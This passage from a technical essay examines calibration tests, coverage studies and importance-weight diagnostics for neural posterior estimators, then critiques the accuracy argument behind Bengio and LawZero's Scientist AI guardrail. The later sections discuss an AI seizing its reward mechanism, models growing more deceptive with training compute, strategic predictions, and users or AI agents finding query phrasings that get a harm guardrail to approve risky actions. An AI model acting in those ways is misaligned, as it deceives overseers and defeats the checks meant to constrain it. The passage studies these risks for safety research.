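3. Draw L parameters from the network's posterior for those data.
4. Record the rank of the original parameter, which is the number of the L draws that are smaller than it.

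If the network's posterior is exact, the original parameter is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to L among the L draws. This is because, among all simulations that yield the same data, the original parameters follow the exact posterior, so the original parameter and the draws come from the same distribution. With 99 draws per simulation and 2,000 simulations, each of the 100 possible ranks should occur about 20 times. A count below about 10 or above about 32 would be unusual.

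The shape of the histogram indicates the type of error. If the network's posteriors are too narrow, the original parameter often falls outside all the draws, so the lowest and highest ranks are too common. If they are too wide, the middle ranks are too common. If they are centered too low, the original parameter tends to rank high. With several parameters, researchers make a separate histogram for each.

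In the earlier Gaussian model, the encoder that stopped training at slope 0.4 outputs N(0.4x, 1/2) instead of the exact N(x/2, 1/2). Over many simulations, the encoder's 95% interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time, and a calibration test would need about 9,000 simulations to distinguish that from 95%. But at x = 10, it contains the true value only 71% of the time. Talts and colleagues warn that the test offers no guarantee for any single observation.

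### Wrong posteriors that pass the test

A network that returns the prior whatever the data passes the rank test exactly. The original parameter and the network's L draws all come from the prior, so every rank is again equally likely.

Many other wrong answers pass too. Suppose the Gaussian encoder outputs a mean of ax and a variance of ½ + 2(a − ½)². Averaged over simulations, the squared difference between the true value and ax is exactly that variance, so the ranks are uniform for any a:

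- With a = 0.5, the output is the exact posterior.
- With a = 0.4, the variance is 0.52, and the 95% interval at x = 10 contains the true value only 72% of the time.
- With a = 0, the output is the prior.
- With a = −0.5, the variance is 2.5, and the mean moves in the wrong direction as the measurement changes.

Talts and colleagues motivated their test with a different property, which is that exact posteriors, averaged over simulated data, equal the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that a network can satisfy either property without the other. For example, the outputs with a = 0.4 average to a distribution with variance 0.84, while the prior has variance 1. Comparing that average with the prior would reveal this network's error, but not the error of the network that returns the prior.

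As a remedy, Modrák and colleagues rank a quantity that depends on both the data and the parameter. When a network returns the prior, the true value tends to rank high if x is positive and low if x is negative, and these errors cancel in the histogram. Reversing the order when x is negative makes the errors add up instead.

The likelihood is a more general test quantity. In the Gaussian model, the true value has a higher likelihood than a random draw from the exact posterior half the time, but a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time. For draws from the network with a = 0.4 and variance 0.52, the figure is 54%, so detecting this smaller error takes a few hundred simulations.

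Modrák and colleagues tried the likelihood as a calibration test quantity on a two-parameter Gaussian model. With three data points, it needed only a handful of simulations to detect a network that returned the prior, and about 20 to detect one that ignored a single point. When the network ignored one point out of twenty, the likelihood of the whole data set showed little discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. The likelihood also detected missing correlations between parameters, which separate histograms for each parameter cannot detect.

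Every wrong posterior provably fails the calibration test for some data-dependent quantity. The proof uses the ratio of the exact posterior to the network's, which a tester cannot calculate without knowing the exact posterior. In practice the tester has to guess which quantities might reveal an error. The likelihood is one candidate, but many simulators have no formula for it.

### Coverage tests and tests for one data set

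Expected coverage is the share of simulations in which a region of the network's posterior contains the true parameter. The region is usually the smallest one that holds, say, 95% of the network's probability. Finding it requires the network's probability density, which some generative models do not provide. A network that returns the prior also passes this test.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposed TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), a test that needs only samples. For each simulation, the tester picks a reference point and finds the fraction of the network's draws that lie closer to it than the true parameter does. If the posterior is exact, this fraction is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Because the distance can involve all the parameters at once, TARP tests the joint posterior.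 Lemos and colleagues used it on a 256-parameter problem, reconstructing the image of a distorted galaxy, and 500 simulations were enough to detect a slightly biased sampler.

They also prove that a network with correct coverage for every way of choosing reference points from the data must return the exact posterior, provided that both distributions are continuous and the network gives nonzero probability wherever the posterior does. A real test tries only one or a few ways of choosing the points. The choice matters, because a network that returned the prior passed when the reference points were unrelated to the data and failed when they depended on it.

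TARP is now common in astronomy. *Simulation based inference of the ionization history* (2025) used 1,986 test simulations and found a slight bias in both of its networks. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) plots expected coverage against the stated level and takes a curve above the diagonal to mean that the posteriors are too wide, and a curve below it to mean that they are too narrow. That rule works for tests based on the smallest credible region, but not for TARP. When a posterior is too narrow, nearly all or nearly none of its draws lie closer to the reference point than the true value does, so the TARP curve is above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones.

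*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes two newer tests that examine the posterior for a particular data set. The local classifier test trains a second network to distinguish true parameter–data pairs from pairs whose parameter came from the inference network. If the best possible classifier cannot tell them apart, the posterior is exact. A real classifier may fail to tell them apart because it is poorly designed or undertrained, and Li and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on such choices. The classifier also learns from simulated data, so it would have almost no training examples near x = 10 in the Gaussian example. The other test, posterior simulation-based calibration, runs new simulations for each observed data set and requires an inference network that accepts inputs twice the usual size. Passing it is necessary for an accurate posterior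 but does not prove accuracy.

### How often trained networks are overconfident

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured expected coverage for seven inference methods. The two amortized methods were neural posterior estimation, which trains a network to output the posterior, and neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier whose output gives the ratio of posterior to prior. Three were sequential versions of neural methods, which concentrate their simulations on one observed data set. The last two were forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps parameters whose simulated data resemble the observations.

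The seven benchmarks included a toy problem, an epidemic on a grid, a queue, and the masses of colliding black holes. Each method had a budget of between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For the amortized methods, the researchers trained five networks per budget and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. The non-amortized methods fit one data set at a time, so the researchers repeated the entire procedure for 300 data sets. Evaluating an amortized method took about 200 days of processor time on average, compared with about 2,800 for a non-amortized one.

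Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark, in that its regions contained the true parameter less often than they should. The problem was worse with few simulations and for the non-amortized methods, but running many simulations did not always remove it. Hermans and colleagues plot coverage for each method, benchmark and simulation budget, but do not give an overall rate of overconfidence. Their study also does not establish how often a network in ordinary use would be overconfident. The benchmarks had at most three parameters and assumed a correct simulator, and the researchers expected similar or worse results with more parameters.

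Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations gave higher coverage than a typical single network, though the averaged posterior could still be overconfident. Training each network on a random resample of the simulations did not always help. A researcher can also relabel a network's regions, reporting its 99% regions as 95% regions if they contain the true parameter 95% of the time. This corrects the average coverage, but the regions for some data sets may still be too small.

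Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide over ones that are too narrow, because excluding a true value does more damage than failing to exclude a false one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) returns to the study and calls perfect posteriors unfeasible, but treats avoiding overconfidence as realistic. Li and colleagues list later remedies, including new training objectives and post-training corrections. A wide posterior is not always cautious, though. If the data make a dangerous theory probable, a network that spreads probability too evenly will underestimate the harm.

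High coverage also does not show that a network has learned much from the data, so Hermans and colleagues recommend measuring information gain as well, which is the average increase in the log probability of the true parameter when the posterior replaces the prior. In the Gaussian model, the information gain is zero for a network that returns the prior, 0.327 nats for the calibrated network with a = 0.4, and 0.347 nats for the exact posterior. Without knowing the exact posterior, a user could not tell that 0.327 nats is below the achievable value.

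### How many simulations training needs

Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, studied how the number of training simulations, N, must grow with the number of observations in each data set, n. In one experiment, a network inferred the rate at which microscopic particles occur in steel. With n = 1,000, its intervals contained the true rate this often across 100 repetitions:

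| Training simulations | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| About 6,900 | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| About 31,600 | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 90% | 95% |

With only 100 repetitions, the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the estimates in the first row are clearly too conservative. Approximate Bayesian computation needed more than ten million simulations for the same problem.

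Too few simulations made the posterior too wide here. Li and colleagues note that training on KL(p ‖ q) tends to produce wide posteriors when training is insufficient. But Hermans and colleagues often found posteriors that were too narrow, so this tendency is not reliable enough to count as a safety margin.

Frazier and colleagues also derive a general requirement. As observations accumulate, an exact posterior usually narrows in proportion to 1/√n. For the network to keep up, apart from a logarithmic factor, N must grow at least as fast as

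n^(1 + d/(2β)) × log n

Here d is the number of parameters plus the number of summary statistics that describe the data, and β measures how smoothly the posterior varies. With five parameters, ten summaries, n = 1,000 and β = 10, the power of n is about 178,000, the figure Frazier and colleagues quote. Including the log n factor raises it to about 1.2 million. With β = 5, the power alone is about 32 million. The formula has an unknown constant in front, so it describes how the requirement grows but does not give its exact size.

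Two assumptions limit what this theory implies about finite-training error. The first is that training finds weights that fit the simulations as well as possible, which excludes the error from stopping early. The second is that the network learns from simulations at the best rate any method could achieve for posteriors of that smoothness, and Frazier and colleagues know of no proof that the usual networks reach that rate.

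The observed data must also resemble the training data. Frazier and colleagues demonstrated this with a time-series model whose variance is always at least 1. More training simulations reduced the network's divergence from the exact posterior when the data summary had a variance of 0.99, but not when it had a variance of 0.01.

### Correcting the network's draws with importance weights

If the prior and likelihood have formulas, a researcher can compare them with the network's output on the actual observations. Each draw θ receives an importance weight:

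w(θ) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / q(θ | x)

A large weight means the network produces θ too rarely. If the network gives some probability to everything that the posterior does, weighted averages of the draws converge to exact posterior averages as the number of draws grows. The normalizing constant scales every weight equally, so it cancels.

The effective sample size estimates how many exact posterior draws the weighted draws are worth:

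effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. At x = 10, the Gaussian encoder with slope 0.4 and variance 1/2 is 1 nat from the exact posterior, and 2,000 of its weighted draws are equivalent to about 270 exact ones. Weighting can therefore correct this error with little computation.

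Very large weights may be so rare that a moderate sample contains few or none of them. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) estimate how common they are from the largest weights in the sample, such as the top 134 of 2,000. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these weights and replace them with smoother values from the fitted curve. The curve's shape parameter, k, describes how slowly the probability declines as weights get larger. If k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, and if it is above 1, their mean is also infinite. Vehtari and colleagues found the smoothed estimates useful for k up to about 0.7 and unreliable beyond that.

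For example, suppose the exact posterior is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the network outputs an exponential with a smaller mean s. Then k = 1 − s, so k reaches 0.7 when the network's mean is 30% of the correct one. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) applied the diagnostic to variational inference. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the 0.7 threshold. Li and colleagues apply a stricter limit when there are fewer than about 2,000 draws. For S draws, the limit is 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, which is 0.5 for 100 draws.

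### How many draws the weights need

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws needed is roughly

exp( KL(p ‖ q) )

where p is the exact posterior and q is the network's. Far fewer draws are not enough, and far more are unnecessary. A divergence of 10 nats requires about 22,000 draws, 20 nats about 490 million, and 30 nats about 10 trillion. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same threshold for rare-event problems. The large gaps measured on variational autoencoders cannot go straight into this formula, because they are values of KL(q ‖ p).

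The rule is accurate only when the log weight varies little across the posterior. The Gaussian encoder whose mean levels off at 2 is 9 nats from the posterior at x = 10, so the rule gives about 8,100 draws. But its log weights have a standard deviation of 4.2 nats, so the number of draws actually needed could be many times larger.

The rule can also fail when the network nearly omits one hypothesis. The earlier network gave theory 3 a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2, but KL(p ‖ q) was only 0.88 nats, so the rule gives two or three draws. Theory 3 appears on average only once in a thousand draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a second result, for estimating the probability of a particular event to within a small percentage, which replaces p with the posterior restricted to that event. For theory 3 the divergence becomes ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, and the rule correctly gives a thousand draws.

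### Why the weights can miss a region

With a thousand draws from this network, there is a 37% chance that theory 3 never appears. If it doesn't, all the draws are of theories 1 and 2 and have the same weight, about 0.04. The effective sample size is then 1,000, the maximum possible, and neither it nor the largest weights indicate that the predicted harm is far too low.

If theory 3 appears once, its weight is 10. The weighted estimate of its probability is then 0.2, which is correct, but the effective sample size falls to about 25. The effective sample size is therefore poor when the estimate happens to be right, even though it looks perfect when the estimate is badly wrong. The GFlowNet's on-policy loss had the same weakness.

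This problem affects many diagnostics that use only the network's draws. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how effective sample size is closely linked to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. But a tester estimates that divergence from the same draws, so the estimate also misses theory 3. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common stopping rule, which ends sampling once the estimated variance is small, will probably be met by a sample size that does not depend on how difficult the problem is.

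They suggest watching the largest weight's average share of the total instead, but give a counterexample. Suppose the network spreads its probability evenly over a million possibilities, while the posterior gives about half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly. With 10,000 draws, there is a 99% chance of missing that one. All the weights are then equal and the largest share is only 0.01%, so the check fails to detect the problem.

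Calibration tests do not have this blind spot, because they draw parameters from the prior, which includes theory 3 regardless of what the network outputs. A tester who looked only at the simulations that produced these observations would find theory 3 true in a fifth of them. When the data can take many values, however, exact matches are too rare for this check, and averaging over other data sets can hide the error.

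### When to switch to slower inference

Li and colleagues combine these checks to reserve slow inference for difficult data sets. They first test the network's calibration on simulations. For each real data set, they then measure how far its summary statistics are from the training average, accounting for the covariance of the statistics. If the distance is within the range of the closest 95% of training data sets, they accept the network's draws without further checks.

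Otherwise they calculate importance weights for 2,000 draws and accept the smoothed result if k is at most 0.7. If k is higher, they run 2,048 short MCMC chains, starting from the network's draws, and check that the chains agree. The table shows how many data sets each step resolved in four problems:

| Problem | Data sets | Network alone | Weights | MCMC | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 |
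| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 |

The procedure was between 5 and 120 times as fast as running MCMC on all the data. For the extreme-value problem, Li and colleagues generated test data from a prior twice as wide as the training prior, which explains why the first step rejected almost half of the data. In the yes-or-no problem, all the data came from the training distribution, so most of the 5% that the first step rejected were false alarms.

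The first step is the least reliable because it checks whether the data are unusual, not whether the posterior is accurate. Li and colleagues say that a smaller distance does not always mean a better posterior. In comparisons with long MCMC runs, the draws accepted at this step were good for most data sets but less accurate than those from the later steps. For high-stakes uses, they suggest calculating weights for every data set and running MCMC where necessary. The weights took between 0.06 and 3 seconds per accepted data set, and MCMC took between 4 and 57 seconds. Both the weights and MCMC require a likelihood that the researcher can calculate, so researchers can use only the first step with a simulator that lacks one.

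## The argument that more computing power makes Scientist AI accurate

Importance weights and MCMC both need a computable likelihood. Scientist AI would answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether an action will cause harm, and nobody has a likelihood formula for those. Its designers instead argue that the training objective has a single best solution, the exact posterior, and that more computation should bring the network closer to it. For unlimited computation, this follows from their premises, but one of those premises is that training succeeds. The argument also does not quantify the error of a network whose training has stopped.

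Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI design in 2025. That year he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. In July 2026 he and colleagues published a formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

### The dataset, the Predictor and the Explainer

The 2026 design starts from a fixed dataset of true statements, prepared by sorting raw sources in a process called contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results enter as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record of who said it and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward enters as a record that the Society said so in 2025. The system has to infer the probability of the separate statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The 2026 paper lists requirements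 for contextualization but does not supply a finished algorithm.

Let P(y | x) be the exact posterior probability that statement y is true, given a context x and everything in the dataset. The Predictor is a neural network that outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of P(y | x). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example query "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor outputs 0.05. The exact posterior averages over causal models, which are programs describing how the truth of each statement depends on others. These models correspond to the three theories in the running example, and the prior gives higher probability to short ones.

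The Explainer is a second trained model that proposes latent statements, which are unobserved statements that could help to answer a query. If the query is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, a latent statement could be a sketch of a proof. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. Whenever the dataset records that someone made a claim, the Explainer must propose the truth of that claim as one possible explanation. The Predictor is therefore also trained on claims that no direct observation settles.

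In use, the system can either return the Predictor's direct output or sample truth values for the latent statements and average the Predictor's answers over the samples. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct output to fast intuition, which may be incoherent, and the averaging to slower reasoning.

### Why a posterior leaves no room for strategy

Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The exact posterior is non-strategic because it depends only on the prior, the possible causal models and the data, not on what happens after someone reads the answer.

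If training rewarded a predictor for accuracy after deployment, it could favour answers that made the world easier to predict. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also wants to predict the result correctly. The player could predict a loss and then lose on purpose. The Scientist AI design therefore keeps the dataset fixed during each training run and bans any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing an answer.

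A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could not slant its answers, because each query would have only one permitted answer. The exception is a query whose context has zero probability, such as a contradiction. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, and any output satisfies the objective, so the 2025 proposal would exclude such queries. A Predictor that only approximates the posterior has more room to slant its answers, and the finite-training error measures how much.

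Honesty in this sense doesn't rule out being wrong, because the posterior itself can be mistaken when the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

### The case for more computation

The 2025 proposal contrasts this with training by reward. An AI that maximizes reward might do best by taking control of the mechanism that issues its rewards. A weak system would probably never find that strategy, but a stronger one might, so more computation can make the outcome worse. Bengio and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that language models become more prone to deceptive behaviour as training computation increases.

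The best solution to Scientist AI's training problem is the correct probability, so better optimization should produce better answers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the approach offers "hard safety guarantees asymptotically" as computation increases.

They also argue that a shortage of real data need not limit the network. In the 2025 version, a world model learns theories from real observations and then generates imaginary cases. A second network, called the inference machine, learns to answer questions from these cases. Go illustrates why this division could help. Its rules take about a page of code, but playing it well requires a large network. A program containing the rules can generate as many practice games as the available computing power allows, and AlphaGo surpassed human players partly by training on such games. If the laws governing the world are also simple compared with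 the computation needed to apply them, a modest amount of real data could identify the laws, and simulation could supply the rest of the training data.

If Scientist AI fails to match the posterior, it has not reached its training optimum, and more computation could in principle fix this. This is an advantage over reward training, where a badly chosen reward can make the optimum itself dangerous and a better optimizer does not help.

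A unique optimum isn't enough to give Scientist AI this advantage. The standard objective for predicting the next word also has one, which is the true distribution of next words in the training text. A language model that reached it would reproduce human errors and lies as often as they occur in that text. Scientist AI's advantage depends both on changing the target from what people write to what is true and on reaching that target.

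### What the 2026 paper proves and what it assumes

The 2026 paper uses the labels "Theorem" and "Proposition" for results that follow by deduction, and "Claim" and "Assumption" for statements that rest on informal arguments. A "Requirement" is a condition that a real system would have to meet. The accuracy argument uses all of these except a theorem:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| At least one possible causal model is correct | Requirement 3.11 |
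| The data become fully informative as they accumulate | Requirement 3.16 |
| The objective's only minimum is the exact posterior | Requirement 3.34 |
| The Predictor understands statements as intended | Assumption 4.11 |
| Training converges to the posterior on deployment queries | Assumption 4.13 |
| Confident errors become rare | Proposition 4.14, which depends on Assumption 4.13 |
| The Predictor can decide whether a posterior lies in a given range | Claim 4.18, which depends on Assumption 4.13 |
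| The Predictor is accurate | Claim 4.19, which depends on Assumptions 4.11 and 4.13 |

Assumption 4.13 concerns the queries that the Predictor will meet in use. Let λ give the share of those queries that satisfy a condition, and let Q_t be the Predictor after t training steps. The assumption is that some sequence of tolerances δ_t shrinks to zero while

λ( |Q_t(y | x) − P(y | x)| > δ_t ) → 0

In words, the share of queries with an error above the tolerance goes to zero, even though the tolerance keeps getting stricter.

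Proposition 4.14 deals with confident errors. For a small number ρ, the Predictor makes a confident error if its output is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that value. With ρ = 0.04, an output below 2% is a confident error if the correct probability is above 4%. The network that dropped theory 3 makes such an error, because it outputs a 0.775% probability of harm when the posterior is 4.62%. With ρ = 0.1, the same output would not count, because the posterior is below 10%.

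In any confident error, the output and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. Since the tolerance δ_t shrinks to zero, it eventually falls below ρ/2, and from then on every confident error exceeds it. By Assumption 4.13, the share of queries with errors above δ_t goes to zero, so the share with confident errors does too.

The deduction is correct but adds little to the assumption, because if almost every answer is almost exact, confident errors must be rare. The proof also shows only that a sufficient training time exists for any desired error rate, not how long it is.

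To meet Requirement 3.34, an objective must also ensure that whenever a sequence of Predictors has a loss approaching zero, its answers approach the posterior on every query. If the mix of deployment queries is fixed, this convergence implies Assumption 4.13. The only gap left in the argument is then the assumption that training drives the loss to zero.

### From a unique minimum to a trained network

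Requirement 3.34 describes the objective as a function of the Predictor's answers. If training could adjust each answer separately, a simple loss such as squared error would lead every answer to its correct value. But training adjusts network weights that all the answers share. A change that improves one answer can worsen another, and the loss can have flat regions or local minima even though only one set of answers is optimal. In the GFlowNet example, the gradient almost vanished while a theory with a posterior probability of 20% was missing.

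A network of fixed size may also be unable to represent the posterior, in which case its loss cannot fall below some positive value however long it trains. The convergence argument therefore requires the network to grow as well as train for longer. Bengio and colleagues do propose using as large a network as possible.

Proposition 4.16 of the 2026 paper concerns statements whose truth can be deduced from the data. Its proof goes directly from the uniqueness of the minimum to the conclusion that the Predictor approaches it "with enough computation". That step also needs the assumption that training succeeds. Because the minimum is unique, the loss can't converge to zero at a wrong set of answers, but it could still stop falling before it reaches zero.

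Experience with large networks makes the assumption more plausible than theory alone does. Bengio and colleagues note that larger networks, more data and more computation have steadily improved AI capabilities over the past decade. But language models learn from text in which the correct next word is visible. The answer may never appear in the data for a latent statement, such as whether an author was lying, and nobody has shown that a Predictor's error on such statements would fall as smoothly.

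A model with a very low average loss could still make important mistakes. Under the 2026 paper's safety requirements, the objective is a weighted average of losses on individual queries, with a minimum total weight on safety-relevant ones. Suppose those queries have 1% of the weight, the loss is a KL divergence, and the overall average has fallen to 0.0001 nats. If all the remaining loss came from the safety queries, their average would be 0.01 nats. An output of 0.775% when the correct figure is 4.62% gives a loss of about 0.045 nats, so more than a fifth of the safety queries could have an error of that size.

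### Convergence without a rate

Suppose that one Predictor has a large error on a share 1/√t of deployment queries after t steps. After a trillion steps, that share is one in a million. If another Predictor's share is 1/ln t, it is still 3.6% after a trillion steps, and halving it takes a trillion times as many steps. Both Predictors satisfy Assumption 4.13, as would one that made no progress for the first trillion steps and then improved quickly.

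Convergence also doesn't mean that each increase in computation helps. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a larger network would "always get improvements in performance". In their 2026 paper they are more careful, at least about statements whose truth the data determine, and note that the error rate need not fall steadily when data or computation is finite. If error can rise before it falls, doubling the training budget doesn't guarantee a more accurate Predictor.

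The 2026 paper considers only queries up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many, and a table with one entry per query could hold the whole posterior. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible queries of 100 tokens. A statement about unlimited computation can be irrelevant in practice, because it would be true even of a method that filled in this table one entry at a time.

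For some posteriors, it is impossible to calculate how fast an algorithm's estimates approach the true values. The 2025 proposal cites Ray Solomonoff when it describes the preference for short theories, and his prior covers every computer program. Algorithms can approach Solomonoff's probabilities, but none can calculate a bound on its remaining error that shrinks to zero. Being able to calculate such a bound would make the probabilities computable, and they are not. A working Predictor would presumably use a more manageable prior, but the hardness of approximate inference still makes it very unlikely that one network of practical size could be accurate on every query.

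The closest measurements come from prior-data fitted networks, which also learn posterior predictions from unlimited simulated data. In experiments by Hülskamp and colleagues, training on more simulated data sets sharply reduced the estimation error, but copies of a network still disagreed on some real-world predictions. These results support the claim that more training helps, but they also suggest that errors on unusual inputs can shrink much more slowly than the average error.

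The 2026 paper explicitly places finite-compute and finite-data corrections to its accuracy claims outside its scope. It also leaves for future work the problem of measuring how far limited computation has left the Predictor from the posterior. That distance is the main thing a user would need to know about a Predictor proposed for deployment.

### The queries met in deployment

Assumption 4.13 allows errors on rare queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some queries, and they compare this to an established scientific theory failing in conditions nobody had tested. If the Predictor is confidently wrong on one query in a million, a guardrail that checks 100 million actions a day will make about 100 such errors daily.

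Those errors may also be more common among the queries that matter most. A guardrail is meant to catch unusual and dangerous actions, which may be a tiny share of what the Predictor evaluates. The Predictor's error rate on those actions could stay high even when λ, which covers all queries, shows almost no errors.

Simulation offers a partial remedy. The 2025 proposal notes that synthetic data can include high-risk situations far more often than they occur in reality, an approach that developers of self-driving cars already use. A designer could train the Predictor on simulated disasters, but this helps only with disasters that the world model can generate.

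The mix of queries can also change after training. Users or AI agents whose actions the guardrail checks might learn which descriptions of an action get approved and submit more of them. If they find descriptions for which the Predictor underestimates harm, those queries will no longer be rare. The assumption holds the deployment distribution fixed as training time grows, so it doesn't cover a shift toward queries the Predictor still gets wrong. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial queries outside its scope, though Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give some protection against them.

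### Errors that synthetic data pass on

Unlimited synthetic data can train the inference machine to match the world model, but it will match the exact posterior only if the world model is also correct. Suppose the world model gives the three theories weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so its simulations never include theory 3. Even an inference machine trained perfectly on infinitely many of these simulations would put the probability of harm at 0.775%.

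The world model is a trained network and can miss theories. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for probable theories to searching for mountains while nearly blind, with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain can suggest where to look, but only visiting every point on the map would guarantee finding every mountain. They propose giving the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate. That would prevent it from overlooking a danger that scientists have already described, but not one that requires a new theory.

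In the 2026 version, the Explainer creates a similar dependence. It determines which latent statements the Predictor is trained on, so the Predictor gets little direct training on explanations that the Explainer never proposes and has to generalize to them from others.

Limited computation can also distort the weights of theories that the system has found. Calculating how well a theory explains the data often requires an intractable sum, which the 2025 proposal would approximate with the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues expect this approximation to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They present this partly as a benefit. Quantum physics requires too much computation to apply to large molecules, so a system with limited computation would rely on the approximations of chemistry, as human scientists do.

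The same effect could hide a danger. Suppose the inference machine underestimates theory 3's likelihood by a factor of ten because its predictions are hard to compute. Theory 3's posterior probability then falls from 20% to 2.4%, and predicted harm from 4.62% to 1.24%. More computation should reduce this error, but at any given compute budget the estimate is biased against the theories that are hardest to evaluate.

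### More computation does not add evidence

The posterior is fixed once the dataset is fixed. Bengio and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it turns generalizing to new cases into an optimization problem. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle the separate question of whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

Under Requirement 3.16, the dataset must, in the limit as it grows, contain all the information about the true causal model that observations could provide. This too constrains only the limit, so any particular dataset can be uninformative about a particular danger. A perfect Predictor would then give a probability that reflects the prior more than the actual danger.

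The prior depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, because each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability. Suppose theory 3 takes ten more bits to express in one language than in another, while the other two theories stay the same length. Its prior falls by a factor of 1,024, its posterior probability falls from 20% to about 0.02%, and predicted harm falls from 4.62% to 0.78%. Both posteriors are exact, and no amount of computation would show which language is better. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that theories containing hidden agendas are improbable, but it equally lowers the prior of a true theory that describes a complicated way an action could cause harm. They call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

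More observations would eventually correct a bad prior if theory 3 kept predicting them better than its rivals did. But there may be few such observations for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Confidence intervals, abstention and averaging

The designers anticipate much of this. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider why anyone should trust an approximate posterior when exact inference is intractable and data are finite. They reply that the accuracy guarantees are explicitly asymptotic, as is common in learning theory, and that a real system would handle the remaining error by averaging over latent statements, using safety margins and abstaining.

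Setting a margin requires an estimate of the error. The 2025 proposal would put confidence intervals around the Predictor's probabilities and cites a survey of conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors on cases with known answers. But the correct posterior probabilities are not known. Calibration tests do not supply them, since a calibrated predictor can still be far from the posterior on individual queries. Bengio and colleagues suggest intervals for theories that the system has found but fitted imperfectly. For theories it has missed, they offer only existing human theories and the hope that the system will generalize well.

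Abstention works when the system has some sign that its answer is unreliable. A Predictor that had lost theory 3 might give no such sign. Its estimate of 0.775% would look like ordinary confidence that the action is safe, and several copies that had all lost the theory would give similar estimates.

Averaging over latent statements is the most promising of the three, because it can correct an error as well as respond to one. Suppose the Predictor's direct answer is 0.775% and the Explainer proposes the statement "theory 3 is true". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.2, and puts the chance of harm at 20% when it is true and 0.775% when it is false, the average is

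0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.00775 = 0.0462

This is the exact posterior figure, so the direct answer, which differs from it, was wrong. The system samples truth values instead of adding up both cases, so it also needs enough samples. With ten samples, there is an 11% chance that theory 3 is never sampled as true.

Suppose the Explainer proposes "theory 2 is true" instead. A Predictor that ignores theory 3 gives this a probability of 0.75, and puts the chance of harm at 1% if it is true and 0.1% if it is false. The weighted average is 0.775%, the same as the direct answer. Averaging therefore helps when the Explainer raises the right possibility and the Predictor judges it well, but agreement between the average and the direct answer is not evidence that either has happened.

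*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests this kind of consistency in frontier language models that have had none of Scientist AI's training. The law of total probability requires the two routes to agree, and a predictor that violates it gives different answers depending on how someone breaks up the question. Earlier research found that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. Scientist AI's objective would penalize such inconsistencies, which should remove many errors of the first kind in the example, where the Predictor's answers conflict. It would not by itself remove errors of the second kind, where the answers agree.

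### What developers have tested so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the 2026 paper, describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The paper suggests checking whether the Predictor gives the same answers when queries are paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes a claim from a report that someone made the claim. These tests bear on whether the Predictor understands its queries, but they would not measure its distance from the posterior.

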